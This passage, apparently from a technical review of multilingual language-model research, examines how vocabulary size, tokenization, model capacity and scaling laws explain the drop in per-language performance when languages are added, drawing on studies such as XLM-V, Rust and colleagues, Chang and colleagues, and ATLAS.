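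Researchers at the same company, by then called Meta, later tried a larger vocabulary in *XLM-V* (Liang, Gonen and colleagues, 2023). They point out that 250,000 tokens divided among 100 languages average about 2,500 per language, while the official Chinese standard alone lists 8,105 characters. To build a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens, they sorted the languages into eight groups with similar words and made a separate list for each group. Chinese and Japanese together got about 103,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 29,000 under an older method. They then trained a model using this vocabulary and the same layers, data and training schedule as XLM-R Base.

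| Test, fine-tuned on English | XLM-R Base | XLM-V |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 74.9 | 76.0 |
| Question answering (MLQA) | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| XNLI-style test in ten indigenous languages of the Americas | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| Finding names in text, African languages | 20.9 | 32.1 |
| Average of all seven tests | 55.5 | 59.0 |

XLM-V's gains are modest for the languages in XNLI and large for low-resource ones. Better tokens account for only part of these gains. The new vocabulary also added around 500 million parameters, and it split the American test languages into 11.5% fewer tokens. If it also split the training text into fewer tokens, XLM-V was trained on more text in the same number of steps.

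How a vocabulary is divided matters as well as its size. In shorter training runs, XLM-V beat a model with a million tokens chosen by XLM-R's original method by 1.3 points on XNLI. Increasing the vocabulary beyond a million tokens sometimes made results worse.

A larger study, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026), suggests a reason for that limit. The study compared models of 1.27 billion parameters, trained with 54 different tokenizers on the same mixture of 31 languages. It measured loss per byte because loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits words. The choice of tokenizer affected every language by more than the random variation between training runs, and it tended to matter most for languages with little training data. Leaving a language out when building the tokenizer made the model worse in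 that language in every case examined.

When Meister and colleagues gave small languages a larger share of the vocabulary by weighting them more heavily in building the tokenizer, the models got worse at those languages, especially when training repeated the same text. Perhaps the extra tokens were too rare. A model learns a vector for each token from the passages in which it occurs, and a language with little text provides few passages for a rare token. If so, the amount of training text in a language limits how much vocabulary it can use.

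A vocabulary sized for one language can be too small for even two. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), which trained small models on English and Spanish, found a 52,000-token vocabulary limit too small for its mixed datasets and raised it to 80,000 for all models. The English-only models' vocabularies never reached the new limit.

### Swapping the tokenizer

None of these experiments compares a multilingual model with a monolingual one. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* and tried to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data. They objected that people kept using the curse of multilinguality to justify releasing monolingual models, although nobody had carefully compared the two kinds of model.

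They first compared existing models, namely mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT for 104 languages, and monolingual BERT models for nine languages. They fine-tuned each model on the same tasks, up to five per language, so that the monolingual and multilingual models had the same task training. The monolingual models were usually better, but the gap varied widely. On analysing grammatical structure in Finnish, the monolingual model scored 94.4 and mBERT scored 88.7. In English, the scores were 89.7 and 89.1, and mBERT was slightly ahead in English question answering. The gaps were largest in Finnish, Turkish, Korean and Arabic, and small in English, Japanese and Chinese.

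In the languages with large gaps, mBERT had two disadvantages: its tokenizer split words into many more pieces than the monolingual tokenizers did, and it had trained on less text. The monolingual models had trained on between two times (Korean) and more than 40 times (Turkish) as much. In English, Japanese and Chinese, mBERT and the monolingual models were similar in both respects.

To find out which handicap mattered, Rust and colleagues trained new models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. All of them used only Wikipedia text in the language concerned. For each language, they trained one monolingual model with a monolingual tokenizer and another with mBERT's. They also took mBERT itself, froze its layers and trained new token vectors for it, again once with each tokenizer. The averages over the five languages were as follows (the last column is the plain average of the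 other five):

| Model | Tokenizer | Finding names | Sentiment | Questions | Grammar | Word classes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing monolingual, more data | Monolingual | 91.1 | 92.6 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 89.2 |
| New monolingual | Monolingual | 90.8 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| New monolingual | mBERT's | 90.5 | 90.6 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 96.1 | 87.6 |
| mBERT, new token vectors | Monolingual | 90.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 95.9 | 88.4 |
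| mBERT, new token vectors | mBERT's | 90.3 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 95.9 | 88.0 |
| Original mBERT | mBERT's | 90.4 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 95.6 | 87.6 |

The monolingual tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 direct comparisons. mBERT with new vectors and a monolingual tokenizer outperformed the original mBERT in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task. The amount of training data also mattered, since the existing monolingual models, which were trained on more text, outperformed the new ones in 18 of 24 combinations.

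The last column can be used to roughly divide up the gap of about 1.5 points between the original mBERT and the existing monolingual models. Switching from mBERT's tokenizer to a monolingual one added 0.9 points in the new monolingual models and 0.4 in mBERT, so the tokenizer explains roughly a quarter to just over half of the gap. More data added another 0.7 points. However, an average over such different tasks is crude. The tokenizer's effect ranged from almost nothing for word classes to 2.3 points for question answering.

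The layers account for almost none of the difference, even though mBERT's had to serve 104 languages. With monolingual tokenizers, the new monolingual models averaged 88.5 and mBERT's frozen layers 88.4. With mBERT's tokenizer, the frozen layers were ahead by 0.4 points.

This is the best evidence in this section against the capacity explanation, but it comes from models trained on little text. The Wikipedias in these languages are small compared with web collections, so the models may have had capacity to spare, like the bilingual Czech translation model of Shaham and colleagues. A Finnish model trained on far more text might need all its capacity, and sharing would then hurt it. Rust and colleagues compared monolingual and shared layers only on Wikipedia, so their results don't rule this out.

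### Ambiguous words

Splitting words into pieces could be especially harmful when a model has to work out the meaning of a single word. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, by Sean Trott and Pamela Rivière, used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For 672 English and 812 Spanish pairs, people had rated how closely related the two uses of the word were. Trott and Rivière measured how far apart a model places the two uses and how well this distance predicts the ratings.

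In a comparison of ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual models, the multilingual models, which included XLM-R and mBERT, explained 16 percentage points less of the variation in the ratings after a correction for model size. The correction probably makes this gap look larger than it is, because it counts all parameters, and most of XLM-R Base's parameters are vocabulary entries for other languages. Under the correction, XLM-R Base should do better than the English RoBERTa because it has 278 million parameters to RoBERTa's 125 million, even though its layers are no larger.

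Trott and Rivière found three weaknesses in multilingual models. The uneven spread of the models' vectors explains the least of the penalty. On its own, it predicted the scores about as poorly as knowing that a model was multilingual. Attention predicted them much better, but stronger attention to the word that settles the meaning went with worse results, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Weaker attention is therefore a poor explanation for the penalty.

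Splitting is a more plausible explanation. Multilingual models used about 0.23 more tokens for each ambiguous word. In the statistical model that combines all three factors, each extra token per word goes with a drop of 58 percentage points, so 0.23 extra tokens would mean a drop of about 13 points, most of the penalty. This calculation is rough and rests on a correlation, but Trott and Rivière also suggest that differences in tokenization might produce the other two effects.

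### Models without a vocabulary

The pixel models in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* have no vocabulary but, as described earlier, still got worse when languages were added. The vocabulary therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the size of the decline matters here.

Ilker Kesen and colleagues began with a model of 86 million parameters for English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian. They then trained models of the same size on 8 and 16 languages, and one with 307 million parameters on 16. To keep exposure to each language constant, they enlarged the training batches in proportion to the number of languages. The table gives averages over the original four languages, except for XNLI, which has no Ukrainian test, and GLUE, which is only in English.

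| Test | 4 languages, 86M | 16 languages, 86M | 16 languages, 307M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a sentence | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Finding names | 80.7 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Grammatical structure | 88.3 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| XNLI | 75.4 | 72.6 | 78.3 |
| GLUE | 76.2 | 73.3 | 79.6 |

Adding twelve languages lowered scores on the original four by 1 to 3 points, and the larger model recovered all of the loss. On most of the tests, the two 8-language models scored between the 4-language and 16-language models. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but scores fell from 4 to 16 languages on all five tests.

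An English-only pixel model scored 78.7 on GLUE, 2.5 points more than the four-language model. That difference is harder to interpret, because both models had the same total training, so the English-only model saw four times as much English. The score fell most on a test of judging whether English sentences are grammatical, from 49.4 in the English-only model to 37.5 with 4 languages and 33.3 with 16. The 307-million-parameter model reached 52.1 on that test, but in analysing the grammatical structure of English it scored 90.5, still 2 points below the small English-only model.

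We can't tell from these results how much of XLM-R's fall would remain without a vocabulary to divide. A text model can look up a vector for each token, but a pixel model has to use its layers to recognise words. Kesen and colleagues found that their 12-layer models use about the first quarter of the layers for this visual work. New scripts and spellings, which would compete for vocabulary entries in XLM-R, may therefore compete for space in the layers of a pixel model.

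### How much the vocabulary explains

How much of the gap between multilingual and monolingual models comes from the vocabulary depends on the language. Where the shared tokenizer splits words badly, as mBERT's did in Finnish, Korean and Turkish, the vocabulary accounts for a quarter to just over half of the gap, judging by Rust and colleagues' figures. In English it probably accounts for almost none, because shared vocabularies usually serve English well. XLM-R scores a point below RoBERTa on GLUE more likely because of its layers or because it saw less English.

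The causes of the fall in accuracy from 7 languages to 100 are harder to separate. The fall was 4.1 points, and quadrupling the vocabulary raised the 100-language model's accuracy by a little over 3. If the seven-language model had gained nothing from a larger vocabulary, vocabulary could account for roughly three quarters of the fall. The true share is likely smaller, because the seven-language model would probably have gained something too. Its 128,000 tokens come to only about 18,000 per language, while each monolingual BERT had 40,000. Measuring the share would require training both models with a vocabulary that grows with the number of languages while keeping each language's exposure constant. Conneau and colleagues did neither, and the pixel experiment, which did control exposure, suggests that a fall of a few points would remain.

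## Ten thousand small models in 252 languages

Developers can build a multilingual model around one of its languages, giving that language the same tokens and the same amount of text as in a monolingual model. Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained 1,989 monolingual and 8,454 multilingual models for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2024). They built each multilingual model around one target language in this way and scored it only on that language. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

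### One protected language per model

The team collected text in 1,572 languages, of which 252 had the million training tokens and half a million test tokens needed for the experiment. The tests with smaller amounts of text also included languages that had more, using only part of their text. "Low-resource" here therefore refers to the amount of text used, so English with a million tokens counts as low-resource.

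Chang and colleagues added 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens to the target language's text, split equally among ten other languages. The ten were either the most similar or the least similar to the target among the languages with at least 100 million tokens. The researchers calculated similarity by averaging measures of grammatical features, geographic distance and the number of tokens two languages share. For English, the four most similar languages were Dutch, Swedish, Norwegian and German.

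Each target language kept its own tokenizer of up to 32,000 tokens, and the ten added languages shared a second one of the same size. (Giving all 252 languages their own tokens in one model would have required a vocabulary of 8.1 million tokens.) Each model also made as many passes over the target-language text as its monolingual baseline did, plus one pass over the added text.

| Target-language text | Languages tested | Passes over it | Its share of training when 1B tokens are added |
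|---|---|---|---|
| 1M tokens | 252 | 20 | 2% |
| 10M tokens | 167 | 20 | 17% |
| 100M tokens | 48 | 10 | 50% |
| 1B tokens | 28 | 2 | 67% |

This rules out two of the four explanations for a fall in performance, since the target language loses neither exposure nor vocabulary. The two remaining explanations are that it has fewer parameters to itself and that the other languages' updates conflict with its own. Merging the two vocabularies may also have a small effect, because the model has to pick each next token from about twice as many candidates.

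The models came in three sizes. The smallest monolingual model had 4.6 million parameters and the largest 29.5 million. The second vocabulary raised these figures to 8.7 and 45.8 million in the multilingual models, but the layers, which all eleven languages had to share, stayed the same size. By the formula used above for XLM-R, the layers held about 400,000 parameters in the smallest model and 13 million in the largest, compared with 85 million in XLM-R Base.

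### Performance expressed as an amount of text

A change in loss is hard to interpret on its own and hard to compare between languages, so Chang and colleagues asked how much text a monolingual model would need to match the multilingual one.

They first scored each model by how much better it predicts the test text than a fixed reference, the smallest monolingual model trained on a million tokens:

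$$\ell = \operatorname{mean}_w \log_2 P_{\text{model}}(w) - \operatorname{mean}_w \log_2 P_{\text{reference}}(w)$$

The averages are over the tokens $w$ of the test text. A score of 1 means the model's perplexity is half that of the reference.

Next, they plotted the scores of a language's monolingual models against the amount of training text and fitted a curve for each model size:

$$\ell(x) = c - a\,x^{-b}, \qquad x = \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

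Here $c$ is the score that the curve approaches as text becomes unlimited, and $a$ and $b$ determine how it gets there.

The last step reads the curve backwards. If a multilingual model scores $\ell$, the monolingual text that would give the same score is

$$n_{\text{eq}} = 10^{\left(a/(c-\ell)\right)^{1/b}}$$

When the team added a billion tokens from similar languages to the largest model's training data, the average score for a language with 1 million tokens rose to the level the curve reaches at 1.22 million tokens. Adding 22% more text in the target language would have had the same effect. For a language with a billion tokens, the same addition lowered the score to the level the curve reaches at about 370 million tokens, which is equivalent to removing 63% of the target-language text.

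These percentages can make a modest change in quality look dramatic, because a small model stops learning much from extra text long before a billion tokens. Suppose that going from 370 million tokens to a billion improved a model's perplexity by 3%. A multilingual model whose perplexity was 3% worse than that of the model trained on a billion tokens would then count as having lost 63% of its data.

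The curves are also uncertain. For the 85 languages with fewer than 10 million tokens, the team had only one point to fit, so it borrowed the curve's shape from the high-resource languages. When the researchers hid a monolingual model's true amount of text and estimated it from the other models, their estimates were typically off by a factor of about two. That was a harder test than the main comparisons, which stay closer to the known points and use a curve that passes exactly through the monolingual baseline. Most of the significance tests used the raw scores, so the direction of the effects doesn't depend on the curves.

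*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) had already converted performance into an equivalent amount of data, using a model of 40 million parameters that learned ordinary text first and Python code afterwards. When the model had only 300,000 characters of Python, its earlier training helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that much Python. A gain of 22% is tiny by comparison. The two experiments differ in many ways, one of which is that the Python model finished its training on Python alone, while the models of Chang and colleagues were still learning ten other languages at the end.

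### Small languages gain a little, large ones lose

With a million tokens of target text, adding 100 million or a billion tokens from other languages helped in almost every comparison. The largest gain was equivalent to 33% more text, in the largest model with 100 million tokens from similar languages, while the smallest model gained 12% from the same data. Adding only 10 million tokens made no difference, and a billion helped no more than 100 million.

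The ten least similar languages were still worth 22% in the largest model, two-thirds as much as the most similar ones. A language with little in common with the target can't contribute much useful vocabulary or grammar. The model may have learned general patterns in text from it, such as how often words recur in a passage. Or the extra text may have prevented overfitting, since the baseline trained on the same million tokens 20 times, and the team found that more passes often made it worse. If so, some of the gain is not transfer between languages in the usual sense.

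With 10 million tokens of target-language text, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt the two smaller models but not the largest. With 100 million tokens or more, it hurt all three. The amount of target-language text at which sharing became harmful therefore rose with model size, as expected if limited capacity causes the harm.

At a billion tokens of target text, adding other languages hurt the smallest model as much as removing 88% of that text would have, and the largest as much as removing 63%. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign that limited capacity causes the harm. The comparison probably overstates the difference between the models, because at a billion tokens a smaller model gains less from additional text, so the same harm equates to more lost data. As with the pixel models, the benefit of a larger network doesn't show which of the two remaining explanations is right.

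For languages with 100 million tokens or more, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. This is harder to explain by a shortage of parameters, because a language that shares much of its grammar and vocabulary with the target should need fewer new parameters and so do less harm. Conflicting updates might explain the result, since similar languages would more often use the same parameters in slightly different ways. But the difference was statistically significant in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

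The results also help explain why Rust and colleagues found almost nothing wrong with mBERT's shared layers. Chang and colleagues found harm in networks several times smaller than mBERT, and mostly where the target language had plenty of text.

The experiment varies the amount of text in other languages, but the number of languages is always ten. The number did vary across Rahbar's spelling-correction models, but in that study's main experiment each added language also added data. So neither study shows that the number of languages matters in itself.

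### Which languages make good partners

Among the languages with a million tokens, grammatical similarity best predicted which ones gained. Chang and colleagues compared the three kinds of similarity in the largest model with 100 million added tokens. Grammatical similarity alone accounted for 24.2% of the variation in scores, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%.

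Shared vocabulary may still matter. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share words and borders, so a statistical analysis cannot confidently separate the effects of these features. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) tested vocabulary more directly by varying how much of it two languages shared while controlling for how well the tokenizer split their words. Any overlap helped the model apply what it had learned in one language to tasks in the other. Tokens with the same meaning in both languages helped most, but those with different meanings also helped. The paper tested transfer on tasks, though, and overlap could matter less for predicting text.

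The choice of possible partner languages also limits the conclusion. No Niger-Congo language had 100 million tokens, so the "similar" partners of Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu were all unrelated to them. A Zulu model trained with Xhosa might have gained more.

In *Interference Matrix* (2025), Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues trained two-layer models on every possible pair of 83 languages, with a million text samples per language, and compared them with monolingual models. Every language did worse in every pairing, except that Bosnian gained slightly from Croatian. Sharing a script reduced the harm, but belonging to the same family did not. The harm was often one-sided. Welsh, for instance, did little harm to its partners but was harmed by them.

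All the models trained for 10,000 steps, so each language in a pair got about half the training it had alone. Chang and colleagues avoided this loss of exposure, which makes it less surprising that almost every pair did worse. The differences between partners are more informative, since every pair had the same disadvantage. These differences also appeared in 24-layer models, which were also trained for a fixed number of steps. In a test of recognising what a user wants, Greek scored 45.8% alone, 42.7% on average with Kurdish or Malagasy, and 40.2% with Tamil or Malayalam. Malagasy is unrelated to Greek and uses a different script, so neither family nor script is a dependable guide to a good partner.

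Rahbar looked for a rule too, and found none. Across the ten languages that the model could handle, those with more unusual grammar seemed to do best with more partners, but only because of Turkish and the Indonesian-English mixture, and the pattern disappeared when Rahbar included Spanish and Italian. The size of a language's training set didn't predict the best number of partners either. This seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, but Rahbar's largest dataset has only 57,000 tokens, far below the amounts at which they found harm. The most promising predictor was how well a language did alone. English, German, Dutch and Turkish-German did best with no partners, and languages that scored lower alone tended to do best with more. With only ten languages, even this pattern could be due to chance.

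### From 45 million parameters to a billion

Training all 10,443 of Chang and colleagues' models took less than a 1,500th of the computation used for the original GPT-3. The models' small size made it practical to train so many, but it is also the study's main weakness. Models in everyday use have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters. If limited capacity causes the harm, the harm should be smaller in those models.

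The harm to high-resource languages persists at a billion parameters, but it is modest. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models of that size on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English and one of the others. They compared models trained on the same amount of text in the test language, about 11 billion tokens. The bilingual models' loss in English was 2.6% higher on average. Training with English helped French, made little difference to German, and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese.

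They repeated the experiment with four kinds of tokenizer, from one made for 419 languages to one made for just the two in the model. A tokenizer made for fewer languages gave a better model in every language pair. But the choice of tokenizer barely changed the gap between bilingual and monolingual models, which stayed between 2.3% and 3.1% for English. This supports Chang and colleagues' decision to treat the tokenizer as a separate problem, and suggests that the harm to English comes from sharing the rest of the network.

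A 2.6% rise in loss can't be compared directly with losing 63% of the data, because the units differ and the rise could correspond to a considerable amount of text. In the high-resource tests of Chang and colleagues, the largest monolingual model saw about 68 tokens of the target language per parameter, repeats included, compared with about 11 for von Rad and colleagues. Von Rad and colleagues' models may have suffered less partly because they were further from their limits. They also had only one partner language each, and the team trained each configuration once.

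A less controlled result points the same way. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), on developing a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found that the same amount of English text produced a worse model when the training also included other languages. Adding Chinese made training less efficient, which the paper attributes partly to differences in text quality. Foroutan and colleagues, who also worked with larger models, also partly blame data quality rather than the number of languages.

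Chang and colleagues call a language with a billion tokens high-resource, whereas *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (Paudel, Ginn and colleagues, 2026) classes Nepali as low-resource with 1.6 billion words in FineWeb2, a large public web collection. It lists 262 billion words for Spanish, 11 billion for Hindi, 240 million for Amharic and 59 million for Yoruba. Amharic and Yoruba therefore fall in the middle of the range that Chang and colleagues tested, about where adding text in other languages went from helping to hurting in their small models. That turning point is probably much higher in a model with several billion parameters, so the finding that sharing hurts languages with 100 million tokens should not be applied to such models.

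The benefit to low-resource languages may well grow with model size, since it was nearly three times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. Paudel and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They compared the predictions of small and large models from the same family, for example with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, and found that the predictions tended to differ most in low-resource languages. They attribute this to transfer that large models achieve and small ones miss. The correlation was moderate, and grammar or tokenization could also contribute to it. The quality of the added text may also matter. *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2024) found that better English datasets improved models for languages with little text, provided those languages were close to English.

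Chang and colleagues argued that a model with room for dozens of high-resource languages would be far too large to be practical, so anyone who cares about one language should train a model for that language or for a few related ones. Arnett and Chang (2025) have since described more than 1,000 monolingual models, the Goldfish series, for 350 languages. But the claim about size is an extrapolation from networks with at most 13 million parameters in their layers. Chang and colleagues found that larger models lose less, but not how much larger a model has to be for the loss to disappear. Longpre and colleagues later tried to measure this.

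## How much larger a model must be to add languages

Longpre and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as Chang and colleagues' largest model had. Their paper, *ATLAS*, covers 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, a web collection in more than 400 languages. Most runs used one or two languages, and about 130 fine-tuned an existing multilingual model to see when that beats training from scratch. The team also used about 120 runs to train models of different sizes on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, to find out how much larger a model must be to add languages.

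### A law for the number of languages

Each language in a mixture got an equal share of the training. For a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $K$ languages with $D$ tokens of text in each, the loss in one language followed

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L_\infty$ is again the loss that no model can get below.
- The capacity term, $A K^{\phi}/N^{\alpha}$, is the extra loss caused by the model's limited size. $A$ sets how large it is, and $\alpha$ how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
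- The data term, $B K^{\psi}/D^{\beta}$, is the extra loss caused by limited text, and $B$ and $\beta$ play the same roles there. $D$ counts text in the one language only, so the total is $KD$.
- $\phi$ and $\psi$ determine how the two terms change with the number of languages. For a single language, $K = 1$ and both drop out, which leaves a standard law for monolingual models.

The fit gave $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. Because $\phi$ is positive, the capacity term rises as languages are added to a model of fixed size. Because $\psi$ is negative, the data term falls as languages are added with the same amount of text for each, so text in other languages must be replacing some of the additional text each language would otherwise need. Doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by 8% and lowers the data term by 3%. Going from 1 to 50 languages raises the capacity term by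 54% and lowers the data term by 14%.

The law thus quantifies both the curse of multilinguality and positive transfer. It can't show whether the curse comes from capacity dilution or from conflicting updates, because $\phi$ would reflect any harm that shrinks as the model grows.

### Keeping the loss constant

Suppose the developers of a model for $K$ languages want it to handle $rK$ languages without getting worse at any of the old ones. One way is to bring each term back to its old value. For the capacity term, the new size $N'$ must satisfy

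$$A\,\frac{(rK)^{\phi}}{N'^{\alpha}} = A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}$$

In the same way, the text per language has to change by a factor of $r^{\psi/\beta}$, which is less than 1 because $\psi$ is negative. There are now $r$ times as many languages, so total text grows by $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times total tokens, and therefore grows by

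$$\frac{C'}{C} = r^{\,1+\phi/\alpha+\psi/\beta}$$

Other combinations would also keep the loss constant, such as an even larger model with less text. Longpre and colleagues show that restoring both terms takes the least computation, provided the original model also used the least computation possible for its loss. In such a model, 1% more parameters must lower the loss as much as 1% more text, since otherwise the developers could reach the same loss with less computation by trading one for the other. This fixes the ratio of the two terms, whatever the number of languages. If their sum must also stay the same, each term has to return to its old value.

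The paper doesn't report $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for this law, but its results imply values of about 0.45 and 0.15. The table shows Longpre and colleagues' figures for two and four times as many languages. The row for ten times as many follows from the same exponents.

| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | ×1.18 | ×1.66 | 17% less | ×1.96 |
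| ×4 | ×1.4 | ×2.74 | 32% less | ×3.84 |
| ×10 | ×1.75 | ×5.3 | 47% less | ×9.3 |

For example, take a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages. A model for 40 languages would need 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens, or just under 7 billion per language. Training it would take 3.84 times ($4^{0.97}$) as much computation.

That is only slightly less computation than separate models would need. Four models for ten languages each would take four times the original computation, so a single model for all forty saves only 4%. Replacing 50 monolingual models with one would save about 11%. These figures may overstate the savings, because the comparison gives every model the same multilingual vocabulary. Each separate model could have its own vocabulary, which, as described earlier, lowers the computation needed to reach a given loss.

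The shared model needs less text per language, which matters most for languages with little text available. It also needs less storage, because a model for 50 languages would have about 2.6 times as many parameters as one monolingual model, while 50 separate models would have 50 times as many. But the shared model needs about 2.6 times as much computation as a monolingual one to process a sentence.

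### Models that are small for their data

The law also implies that the curse depends on how a model's size compares with its training data. If the number of languages quadruples while the model's size and the text per language stay the same, the capacity term rises by 16% and the data term falls by 5%. In a model whose balance of size and text reaches its loss with the least compute, the data term is about three times as large as the capacity term, so the two changes cancel out and the loss stays the same.

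The capacity term matters more when the model is smaller relative to its data. When the two terms are equal, the same change raises their sum by about 5%, and when the capacity term is three times the data term, by about 11%. Developers often train a small model for a long time because it is cheaper to run, so many models in use are probably small enough for their data that adding languages hurts them. This agrees with earlier results, in which the models of Chang and colleagues, trained on many tokens per parameter, seemed to lose more from added languages than those of von Rad and colleagues, trained on few. It would also help explain why some studies find no curse in models of similar size.

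Longpre and colleagues also plotted how much worse multilingual models did than monolingual models of the same size. The number of languages affected this gap far more than the model's size or the total amount of text did. But both kinds of model were trained on the same total amount of text, so much of the gap arises because the multilingual models saw less of each language. With 25 billion tokens in total, a model for 50 languages sees only 500 million tokens of each. By the fitted exponents, going from 1 language to 50 raises the data term by about half if the total text is fixed, but lowers it by 14% if the text per language is fixed.

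### How far to trust the exponents

The law assumes equal shares for all languages, which few developers would choose. It also treats repeated text as new. The models with 2 billion parameters or more were trained for at least 30,000 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens per language in the 50-language mixture. MADLAD-400 has 770 million tokens of Swahili, so those models would have gone over the same text more than three times. For smaller languages in the mixture, such as Bambara and Ewe, the repetition must have been much greater.

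The law also takes into account how many languages there are, but not which ones. The team got similar coefficients when they fitted it separately to eight languages, which gives this simplification some support. But the mixtures of up to 32 languages consist almost entirely of languages with plenty of text. Yoruba, Guarani and most of the other low-resource languages appear only in the mixture of 50. At the top of the range, the effect of having more languages is therefore hard to separate from the effect of including languages with less text.

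The exponent of 0.97 is also sensitive to small errors. It comes from starting at 1, adding about 0.24 for capacity and subtracting about 0.27 for transfer. If $\psi$ were $-0.035$ instead of $-0.04$, the shared model would need slightly more compute than separate models instead of slightly less. It is safer to conclude that the two need about the same amount.

Errors of that size are common in this kind of work. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that minor details of training and curve fitting, many of them unreported, can change the results dramatically. The single-language laws in *ATLAS*, which Kudugunta co-wrote, illustrate the problem. For a model trained only on English, the exponent for size and data is 0.41 with an English vocabulary and 0.63 with a multilingual one. For Swahili, the fitted $L_\infty$ is zero, which taken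 literally would mean that a large enough model could predict Swahili text perfectly.

### Two hundred languages

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to 200 languages, with different sampling and a different kind of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Adding experts gives the model more parameters without much more computation per token. The team trained models with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts that use between 93 and 590 million parameters for each token. The largest, with 32 experts, stores 9.7 billion parameters in total.

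Researchers compared the same 12 languages in models trained on 12 languages and on 200, after the same amount of text per language. With one expert, which is an ordinary model, training on 200 languages instead of 12 raised the loss by 0.080 on average, or perplexity by about 8%. The increase in loss was 0.065 with 4 experts, 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32, so 32 experts removed 83% of the penalty. When the team repeated the experiment at one model size with different random seeds, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%.

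This is good evidence that extra parameters relieve the curse of multilinguality even when computation per token barely changes. But experts also let languages use different parameters, which could reduce conflicts between their updates, so either interference or dilution could explain the result.

In the largest models, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss than training on 12, with the same amount of text per language, but later gave a higher one. A capacity term and a data term would together produce this pattern. Early in training, text is scarce and other languages help make up for it, but later the model's size becomes the limit. With 32 experts, the switch came after about 2.7 times as much computation.

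Dag and colleagues also calculated how much more computation a model needs to go from 50 languages to 200, the fourfold increase worked out above. A model with 32 experts needed only 1.92 times the computation to keep the same average loss on the original 50 languages, against 3.84 times in *ATLAS*. Most of the difference comes from sampling. Dag and colleagues used a sampling exponent of 0.3 instead of equal shares, so the 150 added languages, which have less text, took up less of the training. English fell from 9.9% of the mixture to 5.7%, so 1.75 times the original training was enough to restore its exposure. With equal shares, it would have taken four times the original training.

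With 1.92 times the computation, the average loss stayed constant, but 32 of the original 50 languages still had a higher loss than before. Matching the old loss in all 50 took 2.32 times the computation.

Dag and colleagues also tested how well different laws predict the loss of models not used in the fitting. A standard monolingual law had an average error of 0.155 when it used total text and 0.095 when it used text per language. A version of the *ATLAS* law, which adds the number of languages, did no better. Text per language therefore mattered much more for prediction than the number of languages did. However, neither law accounts for experts, and the resulting errors may hide a smaller effect of the number of languages. The team's own law, which includes both experts and the number of languages, had an error of 0.033.

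### How much one language helps another

To compare individual languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models of 2 billion parameters on one language or on an equal mixture of two. They defined a bilingual transfer score for the effect of a source language $s$ on a target language $t$:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = -\,\frac{d_{\text{bi}} - 2\,d_{\text{mono}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{mono}}$ is the number of tokens the monolingual model trained on, set at 42 billion, and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the number the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss in the target language.

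If the source language neither helps nor hurts, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, because only half of them are in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs 94 billion, the score is $-(94-84)/42$, or about $-0.24$. It has then trained on 47 billion tokens of the target language, 12% more than the monolingual model. A score of 1 would mean that it needed only 42 billion tokens in total, and that text in the source language was as useful as text in the target language.

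The average score was $-0.23$ for pairs of languages with the same script and $-0.39$ for pairs with different scripts. These scores mean that a shared model needs about 12% and 20% more target-language text, respectively, than a monolingual model. Most languages therefore slowed each other down slightly. With a data exponent of about 0.15, 20% more text lowers the data term by less than 3%.

Closely related languages helped each other, among them Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese; Swedish and Norwegian; and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the amount, variety and quality of web text in these three languages. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language.

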